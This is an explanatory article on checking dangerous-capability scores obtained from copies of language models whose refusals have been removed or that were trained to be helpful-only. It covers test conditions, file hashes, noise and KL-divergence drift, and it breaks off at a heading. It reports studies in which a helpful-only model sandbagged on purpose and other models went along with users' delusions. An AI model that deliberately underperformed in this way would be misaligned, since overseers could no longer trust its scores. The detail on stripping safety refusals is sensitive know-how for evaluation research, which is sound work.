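# Validation checks before trusting scores from AI models whose refusals have been removed

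## Why evaluators test models with refusals removed, and what can go wrong

Developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a language model could help someone do serious harm, for instance with pathogens or by breaking into computer networks. These evaluations are usually sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme that gives points for correct content. Most released models have gone through safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. This interferes with the test, because a model that knows the answer but refuses gets the same zero as a model that doesn't know it.

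OpenAI's gpt-oss is a model whose weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the released model scored 0.0 on a long-form biology test because it refused to answer. Human experts score roughly 20% on that test. The model exceeded this baseline after further training, which stopped the refusals among other things.

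*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) points out that counting a refusal as zero gives a fair picture of the model as users meet it, while leaving refusals out shows how the model performs when it is willing to answer. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) looks at social bias tests that filter out refusals before scoring and therefore never measure them. Leaving refusals out does little to help on a hazardous test. If a model declines 90 of 100 questions, the ten it answers are probably the most innocent-looking ones, and if it declines all of them, there is nothing left to score. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) similarly notes that when a model refuses nearly everything, an experimenter cannot tell whether an ability is intact behind a "refusal gate" or gone.

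Evaluators test a substitute for the original model (the released model with its safety training intact). They can edit the original's weights directly so that it stops declining, or fine-tune a copy (train it further on additional examples) until it complies. Both methods produce a refusal-removed model, which is often the only substitute available to an outsider with open weights. Evaluators can also use a helpful-only model, which the developer trains to comply with every request. Developers routinely use helpful-only models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several helpful-only snapshots from the course of training, alongside safety-trained snapshots and the final release candidate. Anthropic also ran a helpful-only version of a later model, Mythos 5.1, on a test of automated influence campaigns.

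### The inference

The reasoning from the substitute back to the original goes like this:

1. The copy scores S on the hazardous test.
2. The copy differs from the original only in its willingness to answer.
3. Therefore the original could score S if it were willing.

Step 1 is an observation. The conclusion depends mostly on step 2, which evaluators can't check directly on hazardous questions because the original model refuses to answer them. They have to rely on indirect evidence. They can test whether the two models behave alike on harmless prompts (often with KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are), whether they score alike on ordinary benchmarks, and how much the copy still refuses. These checks are meant to detect any difference between the copy and the original other than willingness to answer.

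There is some evidence that training a model to comply also changes its other behavior. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, examined five existing models that their makers had changed or trained to comply, and found several side effects. Most of the five went along with users' delusions. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful prompts. The helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on simple arithmetic much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5 when its instructions contained a goal that a high score would obstruct. The other models sandbagged less than their originals, or about as much. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports something similar on a smaller scale. A helpful-only GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further fine-tuning, apparently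 as a by-product of the helpful-only training.

These findings do not show that a model's score on a biology test would change, since a model can flatter its users and still know as much virology as before. But sandbagging and leftover refusals can directly affect test scores, and both appeared in models from a developer with full control over the training. Khursheed and colleagues also found that a different style of training reduced several of the side effects, so they are not an unavoidable result of making a model comply. However, some of the models trained that way sandbagged more.

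### How the score can mislead

Suppose the original model would get 60 of 100 test questions right if it tried them all. The evaluator wants to know this number but can't observe it, because the model declines almost every question and scores 3.

The evaluator now makes a copy of the model with its refusals removed. The removal does some damage, so the copy gets only half of the questions it attempts right, and it still declines 10 of the 100 questions. Its score is 90 × 1/2 = 45, which is 15 points too low. Suppose instead that the evaluator removed the refusals by fine-tuning, and that the training examples happened to cover the subject of the test. The copy learns from them, and its accuracy on the questions it attempts rises from a half to two thirds. Its score is then 90 × 2/3 = 60, which is correct only because what the copy learned happens to offset the damage and the remaining refusals.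 If the examples had taught it slightly more, the score would be too high.

In symbols, let *a* be the original's accuracy if it were willing, *d* the loss from damage, *t* the gain from newly taught material, and *r* the residual refusal, meaning the share of questions that the copy still declines. If the declined questions are about as hard as the rest, then

S = (1 − r)(a − d + t)

One score cannot separate four quantities. Of the three that interfere with the measurement, *r* is the easiest to count. However, a simple count will miss hedged answers, which appear to comply but withhold the substance, and these will look like damage.

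Which error matters more depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Damage and reluctance matter most when the evaluator uses a low score to argue that the model is safe to release, since both produce false reassurance. Teaching matters most when the evaluator uses a high score to argue that the original model is already hazardous.

It is hard to tell from scores alone whether fine-tuning taught a model a new ability or brought out one it already had. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that accuracy can improve with more data in either case. The model's score before fine-tuning does not help, because a hidden ability and a missing one look identical from outside. They propose measuring the information learned, in bits. Their method adds up the model's prediction error on each training answer just before it trains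 on that answer, then subtracts the finished model's expected total error on the same number of fresh examples. The remainder estimates how much general structure the training wrote into the weights. They support this with theorems and toy models, so for now it offers evaluators a way to think about the problem more than a ready-made check. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that the type of training does not settle the question, because good enough examples can introduce behaviour that the model would never have produced unaided. A cruder precaution is to read the fine-tuning data, since a few dozen examples on unrelated subjects probably cannot teach much virology.

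### What the original can do, and what someone could make of it

If an evaluator wants to know what the original model can do, teaching it new material while removing its refusals is an error. But if the evaluator wants to know what someone who holds the weights could obtain from them, extra training is part of the threat, so it is fair to test a copy that has learned new material.

Wallace and colleagues separated the effect of removing refusals from the effect of making the model more capable. They made a version of gpt-oss with the refusals removed, which declined almost no unsafe prompts and performed about as well as the original on ordinary benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, to simulate an expert adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The biology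 scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable, with web browsing as one of the main contributors. On the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused, so removing refusals could not raise its scores, and the extra training changed results on professional-level challenges by no more than the margin of error.

Regulation seems to focus more on what someone with a model's weights could get it to do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI requires signatories to test with methods that minimise under-elicitation (getting less out of a model than it can do) and that match the capabilities of likely misusers, and it lists fine-tuning as an example. Testing a refusal-removed model with no added training gives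 only a lower bound on what misusers could achieve, since someone with more skill or money may get further. Such a model is better for learning about the original model, provided that removing refusals changed nothing else.

### What comparisons of originals and copies have found

The broadest published comparison comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, released software that tests open-weight models before and after the removal of refusals, on three measures:

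- Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mild enough that models rarely refuse. The software also reads off which answer letter the model finds most probable, so that even a model about to refuse yields an answer.
- Compliance is the share of 1,111 open-ended harmful requests that the model answers, according to a judge model (a language model that labels replies).
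- Generation quality is a second judge model's rating of answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

The paper defines effective dangerous capabilities as accuracy multiplied by compliance, and the safety gap as the difference in that product between the original model and the copy. Its tests covered Meta's Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The figures below are the biology results for one series of Llama copies, with the original's value first and the copy's second.

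| Llama-3 model | Accuracy | Compliance | Accuracy × compliance | Trivia answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.02 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.80 / 0.58 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.53 | 0.93 / 0.70 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.68 | 0.97 / 0.92 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow, that safety training mostly suppresses compliance and leaves the knowledge in place, and that testing only the original gives a misleading picture of what an open-weight release makes available. The table supports these conclusions, but it also shows why a copy's score needs checking. The 8-billion copy matches its original exactly on multiple choice, yet the quality of its written answers falls from 0.93 to 0.70. An evaluator who checked only the multiple-choice score would have passed this copy, and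 might then have got too low a score from it on any hazardous-capability test that requires written answers.

Some copies also lost accuracy. One copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 8 points on the cybersecurity questions, and one copy of the 72-billion-parameter model lost 9, while other copies of the same two models lost almost nothing. The smallest Qwen model already complied with 74% of the biology requests in its original form, but one of its copies complied with only 51% and was also 6 points less accurate. So the general finding that knowledge survives does not guarantee that it survived in any particular copy.

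The product of a model's knowledge on mild questions and its willingness to answer harsh ones is a rough proxy, as its makers acknowledge. It will be too high if models are worse at the harsh questions.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same organisation, argues that companies should publish results for a model both with and without its safety measures. It sets the criterion that the unmitigated version should be at least as capable as the mitigated one in uncontroversial areas where no refusals occur. The paper adds that such a version may not exist as an earlier stage of training, because developers can train for helpfulness and refusal together, and then someone has to make a helpful-only model for the purpose. A label is also little guarantee that refusals are gone. Meta, for example,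 described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models in them kept refusing.

The criterion is a slightly loose test of the premise that the copy and the original differ only in willingness, because it accepts a copy that scores higher than the original. That is fine for someone asking what a holder of the weights could obtain. For someone asking about the original, however, a higher score is a sign that the copy may have learned something new, and a stricter criterion would limit the difference in both directions. The criterion also applies only to tasks that neither model refuses, which do not include the hazardous test.

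In the same paper, Bowen and colleagues compared five Llama models with refusal-removed copies. Every copy stayed within 2 points of its original on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, and on multiple-choice chemistry. On 39 open-ended chemistry questions, refusals mostly disappeared, falling from 80% to 8% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on those questions did not jump, as it should have if refusals alone had been holding the scores down. It fell from 0.18 to 0.15 in the 8-billion model and from 0.15 to 0.05 in the 1-billion model, stayed level in one of the two 70-billion models, and rose only in the other, from 0.15 to 0.23.

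The copies may have become worse at writing out an answer, or the originals may never have known the answers in this form. The result may also be noise, since 0.15 of 39 questions is six right answers, and the judge model was inconsistent enough that some accuracies came out higher than the refusal rates allowed. Bowen and colleagues put more trust in the multiple-choice results for this reason, which seems fair. Even though all five copies had passed the comparison on harmless material, their open-ended scores could not establish what the originals could do.

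## Making sure the two models are tested under the same conditions

The remaining checks all compare the original model with its refusal-removed copy, so their results can reflect any difference between the two runs, including ones unrelated to refusals. An evaluator who overlooks such a difference may mistake its effect for damage from the removal, or miss real damage that it offsets.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether removing a model's refusals changes how it makes decisions ("abliterated" is a common label for copies with their refusals removed). Originals and copies predicted whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. In a pilot, the copy no longer gave low-confidence answers, so it seemed to have become more certain. However, the pilot used compressed versions of both models, each compressed with different software. When Fafuła repeated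 the work with uncompressed files, the main finding did not hold. One copy reported slightly less confidence than its original, another reported more, and only the wording of the answers still shifted in the direction the pilot had suggested.

### What has to match

A basic condition is that the refusal-removed copy is compared with its parent checkpoint, the exact version of the model it was made from. Developers often release several versions under similar names, such as a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) describes a method for detecting refusal-removed models by comparing them with a reference model. When the reference was the base model instead of the copy's true parent, one of the method's two measurements fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection. Using the wrong parent is a bigger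 problem for an evaluator looking for small side effects, because the comparison also includes the effects of all the training that separates the two versions.

The original model and its refusal-removed copy must also match in numerical precision (how many bits store each number) and quantisation (compressing the model by using fewer bits). *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared ten open-weight models with refusal-removed copies. The copies of one small Qwen model stored 48 components at lower precision than the original, and this alone changed the probabilities the model gave to words.

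A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the word fragments a model reads. One tokenizer Young used had a known defect that changed how it split 3 of 33,165 prompts. Young used the same tokenizer for the original model and its copies, so the defect should have affected them alike.

The chat template is the text the software wraps around each message to mark who is speaking. Using it can raise or lower a model's scores, sometimes by a lot. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), switching from raw prompts to the model's own template raised one model's validity score from 0.622 to 0.781 and another's from 0.287 to 0.576. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the template lowered accuracy on mathematics questions in all six models tested. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a template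 difference afterwards by assuming that it helped or hurt.

The evaluator chooses the other conditions:

- The system prompt is the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, tested originals and third-party copies on cybersecurity tasks. When they added a sentence saying that the work was authorised and isolated, one original went from 17 to 24 successes on 78 tasks, although the uncertainty was wide enough to include no effect.
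- Decoding is the rule for choosing each next token from the model's predictions. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. Young cites an experiment in which changing the decoding settings alone raised the rate of misaligned answers in 11 open models from 0% to more than 95%.
- Reasoning mode determines whether the model writes out its thinking before it answers. Young switched it off for every model, which keeps the comparison fair but limits the findings to that mode. If the hazardous test will run with reasoning on, the checks should too.
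- Serving software loads the model and produces its answers. In Young's study, it silently fell back to a different program for one original model, and in another case it left stray characters in the output. Young repeated both evaluations. A separate fault in the marking software cut the first word from every computer program that the models wrote, so every program failed. A score of zero is hard to miss, but a fault that costs three points could easily pass for damage.

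### Hashing the files

The audit starts by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files' contents. For practical purposes, two files with the same hash are identical. Fafuła hashed all the weight files, configuration files, tokenizers and chat templates of two original models and a copy of each, then compared each pair. At least some of a copy's weights should differ from the original's. The other files should normally match, and the evaluator needs to find out what effect any mismatch has.

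Identical weights are also a bad sign. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a hash check of Pythia, a family of models that researchers use to study training. The files published as the standard version of one model were byte-for-byte copies of a different version. If the same mix-up gave an evaluator two copies of the original model, the pair would pass every drift test and benchmark comparison. The evaluator could detect the error only by noticing that both models still refuse.

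Hashes also let an evaluator use an unofficial source safely. Young loaded one Mistral model from a third party's mirror because the official release lacked files that Young's software needed. The mirror's ten weight files had the same hashes as the official ones.

### Comparing the prompts token by token

Two different template files can produce the same prompt, so comparing the files' hashes is not enough to determine whether the models receive the same text. The next step is to render the full text that each model will receive and compare the resulting tokens.

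In Fafuła's Qwen pair, the copy's template was written differently but produced identical prompts, and the token counts matched in all 1,080 cases. The Gemma pair failed the check because the copy's publisher had included an older template that mishandled the system prompt. The copy received its instructions wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, with line breaks turned into literal "\n" characters. A model can probably still understand such instructions, but Fafuła did not rely on that and discarded the run. All 5,400 of the copy's decisions were collected again using the original's template, and the main effect was stronger in the new run.

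Fafuła checked the logged runs by counting tokens. Equal counts are good evidence that the tokens are the same when the rendered text also matches, but they don't prove it on their own. If the evaluator controls the software, saving the token sequences and comparing them directly is safer.

Zabihi and Pelaseyed found a similar mismatch and could only partly rule out its effect. The original GLM model's template was 10,830 bytes long, while the copy's was 10,644 and matched an earlier public version of the original's. The developer's later change affected how quickly the template checks and reorders tool results. Zabihi and Pelaseyed rendered four kinds of conversation with both templates, including two with tool results, and got identical output each time. But they did not reconstruct the tokens that the models received during the real tasks, which were long sessions with many tool calls,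 so they claim only that the reference prompts matched. The template probably does not explain the difference between the two models, but a rare message format could still have rendered differently.

They could have avoided the doubt by serving both models with one template, as Fafuła did. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a study of four sizes of one model, raises a reasonable objection to imposing a template on a model, which is that a borrowed template may contain a pattern absent from the model's training. The smaller models' template ended in 10 tokens and the larger models' in 14, so the study left each size with its own. However, it used the same template for the trained and untrained versions of each size. A refusal-removed copy and its original are like those two versions, since the copy inherits nearly all its training from the original, so the original's template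 is the natural choice for both.

### Running the original against itself

Even with everything matched, two runs of the same model can give different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size (how many requests the software handles at once). Usually this makes no difference, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the top two tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%.

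Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's scores on AIME'24, a small set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The scores of two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by about 2 points on the same problems and about 1 point on a larger set. At 32-bit precision, the variation nearly vanished.

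The evaluator therefore needs a noise floor, the difference between repeated runs of the original model. If a score has standard deviation σ from run to run, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation σ√2. For the Llama model that Yuan and colleagues tested, σ was 1.9 points on AIME'24, which gives 2.7 points for the difference. A copy that scored 5 points below its original would still be within two standard deviations of no difference. For the reasoning model, two standard deviations is about 26 points, which would make a single comparison on that test useless.

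These figures come from deliberately varied hardware, so an evaluator who keeps the hardware fixed should see less noise. Batch size is harder to control. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab concludes that identical requests get different answers mainly because batch size changes with the load on the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving mode that removes this source of variation.

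A mode that makes runs exactly repeatable is useful for finding faults, but it can make the noise floor look too low. The original will match itself exactly, while any change to the weights, however trivial, can still change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. It seems better to repeat the original's run under the same ordinary variation as the copy's, and to average over several runs. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with multiple runs and error bars where the budget allows, or 32-bit precision for a single greedy run. Zabihi and Pelaseyed kept one run per task and acknowledge that greedy settings do not make it repeatable.

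Each check needs its own noise floor, because scores, refusal counts and probabilities vary by different amounts. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies how token probabilities vary across processor types and batch sizes, which is the variation that matters for KL divergence. After a crash and restart in Young's study, the software measured six versions of one copy a second time, and the refusal counts agreed to within 1 per 100 prompts.

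Repeated runs can also expose a faulty set-up. When Fafuła asked a model the same question five times, the answers disagreed in 45% of cases in the contaminated pilot, compared with 5–9% in the clean study.

### Checking the file that will sit the hazardous test

People who remove refusals from models often try many versions, measure each one in memory and then save the best as a standalone file. The saved file can differ from the version they measured. Young re-scored 46 saved files on the 100 harmful prompts used to select them, and 37 came within two refusals of the earlier count.

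The largest reported shifts occurred where saving the file meant recalculating the change to the weights. Four of these files, rebuilt on a different type of processor, shifted by 5 to 9 refusals per 100 prompts, compared with at most 2 for four others rebuilt on the original machine. The change of processor probably explains the difference, but the model family may have contributed, since the first four were all Qwen and Gemma models and the others were all OLMo and Mistral models.

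One of the drifting files also slightly exceeded Young's limit of 0.1 on first-token KL (the divergence between the two models' predictions for the first token of a reply). The saved file scored 0.107 when it was measured again, so it no longer met the condition that had qualified it for selection.

Drift of this size matters for the final score. The model in the earlier example could answer 60 of 100 hazardous questions correctly. If its copy declines 9 more questions than the evaluator believes, the score drops by about 5 points, and the evaluator will mistake the loss for missing knowledge.

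Young's software does not re-score the model when saving it, so Young found the drift only by testing the saved files separately. For the main study, Young also downloaded the published files again and evaluated those. An evaluator can similarly run every check on the final file, record its hash, and confirm that the hash still matches before the hazardous test. Compressing the file after the checks produces a different model, which needs checking again.

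### Why a publisher's label is not evidence

A name such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" is the publisher's description of a file. As Zabihi and Pelaseyed point out, it does not prove that refusals are the only difference between the copy and the original. The publisher may also have trained the model further, compressed it, or started from a different parent model. Fafuła took both copies from one publisher to keep the method constant, but that publisher's procedure is not fully public.

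A few sensitive prompts can show which file is the original and which is the copy. Fafuła used six, and the originals refused nearly all of them while the copies refused between 0 and 17%. This check would catch swapped labels, but it wouldn't show what else changed. Refusal figures on a model's download page also need caution. One public copy of a Qwen model was listed with 0 refusals on 100 prompts, but in Young's tests it refused 26.4% of 972 other harmful prompts. Both figures may be accurate, since they rest on different prompts and different ways of counting, but the published one would still mislead an evaluator.

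The same goes for the parent model that an uploader names. Hurtado argues that trust has to rest on a hash signed by the original model's publisher, or on equivalent proof from the hardware. Evaluators who reach a copy through a hosting service may have no file to hash. Zabihi and Pelaseyed also examined results from such services, where the records didn't include a fixed version of the models. In those results, the ranking of the GLM original and its copy reversed on the same 120 tasks. The services also differed in software and marking, so nobody can tell from these records whether the models caused the reversal.

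## Measuring drift on harmless prompts with KL divergence

Once the files are right and the test conditions match, the evaluator can check whether the copy still behaves like the original on prompts that both will answer. Comparing their written answers can miss changes, because two models can give the same answer even when one now assigns it a much lower probability. A benchmark score drops only when an answer changes from right to wrong. Damage may therefore not show up in accuracy until it is severe, as Cristofano (2026) argues in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*.

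A finer comparison uses the models' probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. KL divergence measures how much the copy's probabilities differ from the original's.

### The definition, worked by hand

Let P be the original's probabilities for the next token and Q the copy's. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Here is the calculation for a toy vocabulary of three tokens.

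| Token | Original (p) | Copy (q) | log(p/q) | p × log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.154 | 0.108 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.223 | −0.045 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.405 | −0.041 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.023 |

Single terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it equals zero only if the two models' probabilities match for every token. The total is the average drop in log probability from the original to the copy, taken over the tokens the original would write. At 0.023 nats, the copy makes those tokens about 2% less likely on average.

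### Choosing the direction, the prompts and the vocabulary

Swapping P and Q changes the result. In the toy example the change is tiny (0.024 instead of 0.023), but it grows when one model almost never uses a token that the other uses fairly often. Suppose the original opens one reply in ten with an apology and the copy only one in a thousand. The divergence is then 0.37 nats with the original first and 0.10 with the copy first.

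Putting the original model first gives the most weight to outputs it used to produce and the copy has dropped, which suits an evaluator worried about lost ability. Putting the copy first gives the most weight to new behavior, so it may be more useful for checking whether fine-tuning taught the copy something. Cristofano puts the copy first, while Young measures the copy's divergence from the original. A limit chosen for one direction does not apply to the other.

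The result is also an average over a set of prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. Cristofano used encyclopedia passages from WikiText, while Young used 100 harmless instructions. Encyclopedia passages test whether the copy still predicts prose, which is a different task from answering questions. An evaluator planning a written biology test would probably do better with ordinary biology questions that need written answers than with either set.

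Models can refuse even harmless prompts. For a second measure of drift, described below, Young used 350 benign prompts from two safety test sets. The original models refused between 4.3% and 22.3% of them, and the main copies refused between 0 and 7.4%. A good copy should answer harmless requests that the original refuses, so part of the drift on these prompts is intended. An evaluator can measure drift only on the prompts that the original answers, or report results separately for the prompts it answers and those it refuses.

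The prompts should also be held out, meaning they played no part in making or selecting the copy. Young's software searched for versions with few refusals and a low divergence on the same 100 harmless instructions, so a low value on those instructions partly results from the search.

The last choice is how much of the vocabulary to include. Models often have more than 100,000 tokens, and storing a probability for each one at every position takes a lot of memory. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) keeps only the 100 most probable tokens at each position. This loses little when those tokens carry nearly all the probability, but how the rest is handled can matter. If the toy example drops token C, the sum becomes 0.063, almost three times the true value. Rescaling the two remaining probabilities to sum to one gives 0.013, which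 is too low. A safer method is to combine all the omitted tokens into a single "other" token, which can make the result lower than the true divergence but never higher.

### From the first token to the whole answer

First-token KL, the version that takes the least compute, covers only the first token of a reply. Each model processes each prompt once and writes nothing, which is convenient for software that tries many versions of a copy. However, the measure leaves out nearly all of the answer.

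The chain rule for KL divergence shows how much this can leave out. For an answer of n tokens, the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers is a sum:

KL(whole answer) = KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₙ

Here KL₁ is the first-token KL, and each later term is the average divergence at that position when both models are given the same preceding text, written by the original model. No term can be negative, so the first-token KL is a lower bound on the total. It gives no upper bound, because the later terms can be arbitrarily large. For example, a copy that matched the original's first-token probabilities on every prompt and then wrote nonsense would have a first-token KL of zero.

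Small drift per token adds up over a long answer. At 0.05 nats per token, a 400-token answer accumulates 20 nats, so the copy is typically about 500 million times less likely than the original to produce that exact answer. Much of this difference may be harmless, because a long answer can be worded in countless ways and the copy may just word it differently. At each token, the copy is only about 5% less likely to make the original's choice. But a drift of 20 nats could also include errors that matter, and a first-token value of 0.05 would not reveal them.

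An evaluator can measure the later terms by teacher forcing. The software feeds the original model's answer to both models, one token at a time, and records the probabilities each gives for the next token. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines* uses this approach for 50 tokens on each of 100 harmless prompts, which would cover only an eighth of a 400-token answer.

Teacher forcing also has a limitation. The copy always continues from text the original wrote, never from its own mistakes. If it would have gone wrong at token 30 and stayed wrong, the measurement records the disagreement at token 30, but the copy then continues from the original's text. Measuring how far it would have strayed requires letting it write its own answers.

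### Why a log-probability gap is not quite a KL divergence

Young uses a simpler form of teacher forcing that needs only one probability per token from each model. The original answers each prompt by greedy decoding. Both models then score the answer, and the teacher-forced divergence is

D = average over tokens of [log p(original) − log p(copy)]

where p is the probability a model gives to the token that the original wrote. The average runs over all tokens in all answers, so long answers count for more than short ones.

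This would estimate the KL divergence per token if the original model had sampled its answers from its own probabilities. Greedy decoding instead picks the most probable token at each step, which biases the estimate. In the toy example, it picks token A, and the gap is 0.154 nats, nearly seven times the true divergence of 0.023.

Unlike a KL divergence, the gap can be negative. Suppose the original gives the more likely of two tokens a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives the same token 0.9. The gap is −0.41, while the KL divergence is 0.31. If a copy has become more confident in some places and less in others, the gap's errors can partly cancel.

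To get a true estimate, an evaluator can sample many answers from the original model and average the gap over them. Recording the full probability distribution at each position of a greedy answer also gives a proper divergence at each position, but only for that answer. Young's measure is still useful for comparing modified copies of the same original, since they are all scored on the same answers. But a limit such as 0.1 means different things for first-token KL and for a gap averaged over hundreds of tokens.

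Cristofano's results show how much the choice of measure can matter. Besides first-token KL, Cristofano reports perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). The logarithm of the ratio between two models' perplexities equals their average log-probability gap per token, here measured on human-written text instead of the original model's answers. The table gives first-token KL and this log ratio for one set of five copies.

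| Original model | First-token KL (copy first) | Gap per token on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.088 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.337 | 0.110 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.097 | 0.002 |
| Ministral-14B | 0.723 | 0.068 |

Of the five copies, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen copy has by far the largest first-token KL but the second-smallest gap over the full text. The 2-billion copy has the second-smallest first-token KL but the largest gap. The small Ministral copy drifted least by both measures, so first-token KL has some value, but an evaluator who used it to choose the least damaged Qwen copy would have chosen the one that had become worst at predicting text. Cristofano acknowledges that neither measure replaces tests of behaviour.

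### Does drift predict lost ability?

The most direct evidence comes from Young, who made 42 main copies of ten open-weight models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. For each copy, Young took the version with the fewest refusals among those with a first-token KL of at most 0.1. All 42 had therefore passed the same drift check. Young then measured teacher-forced divergence on the 350 benign prompts and ran five benchmarks:

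- MMLU-Pro, exam questions from many subjects (1,000 questions)
- GSM8K, grade-school mathematics problems (500)
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions (541)
- HumanEval, short programming tasks (164)
- MBPP, another set of short programming tasks (500)

Most of the copies did well. The average change across the five benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Teacher-forced divergence ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 nats per token.

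Young then asked whether the copies that had drifted more had also lost more on benchmarks. The analysis covered 56 copies (the 42 main copies, four controls and ten repeats) and used Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). Rho between first-token KL and the change in benchmark scores was −0.03 (95% interval −0.29 to 0.24), so there was no sign of a relationship. For teacher-forced divergence, rho was −0.48 (95% interval −0.66 to −0.24), so copies that drifted more along the whole answer tended to lose more. In the 42 main copies alone, rho was 0.08 for first-token KL and −0.39 for teacher-forced divergence.

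The comparison puts first-token KL at a slight disadvantage. Young had already discarded every version above 0.1, so the remaining values ranged only from about 0.02 to 0.10, while the largest teacher-forced divergence was about 70 times the smallest. A narrow range weakens any correlation. The result still shows that when a copy's first-token KL is below 0.1, the exact value is almost no help in judging how much ability the copy has lost. This matters to an evaluator whose copy comes from a publisher reporting a low KL. The result doesn't show that a first-token KL of 2 is as harmless as one of 0.05.

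A moderate correlation also leaves a lot unexplained. For example, Young made four extra copies with a modified edit as controls. All four were within the limit, but two lost far more than any of the main copies.

| Copy | First-token KL | Teacher-forced divergence | Average benchmark change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, main copy A | 0.069 | 0.007 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B, main copy B | 0.085 | 0.279 | −2.2 |
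| Gemma-4-31B, control | 0.061 | 0.128 | −21.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B, main copy A | 0.047 | 0.030 | −1.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B, main copy B | 0.049 | 0.055 | −4.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B, control | 0.085 | 0.196 | −8.1 |

The Gemma control has the lowest first-token KL of the three Gemma copies, but its benchmark scores fell by far the most. It lost 53 points on HumanEval and 34 on MBPP, but only about 10 each on MMLU-Pro and IFEval. Those four losses account for nearly all of its average loss, so its mathematics score can hardly have changed. The OLMo control also lost the most on the two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. This is plausibly because a single wrong token anywhere in a program makes it fail, while the first token is easy to get right.

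Teacher-forced divergence does better with the OLMo copies, which it ranks correctly. It fails with the Gemma copies, because copy B drifted more than twice as far as the control but lost about a tenth as much. Young also tested eight copies published by others. Four had divergences between 0.085 and 0.151, near that of the Gemma control, and none of those four lost as much as one point on average. A divergence of about 0.13 can evidently accompany either almost no loss or a ruined model.

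*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) found a similar mismatch over a much wider range. Its KL values, which first-token limits did not confine, ran from 0.043 to 1.646 across eight models. The software that reached the lowest KL did not produce the copies that best kept their mathematics scores. The copies that drifted furthest also tended to have the most refusals left (a correlation of 0.87, though the sample is small). So a high KL is not simply a result of removing refusals thoroughly, and some models may just be hard to change cleanly.

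### What harmless prompts leave out

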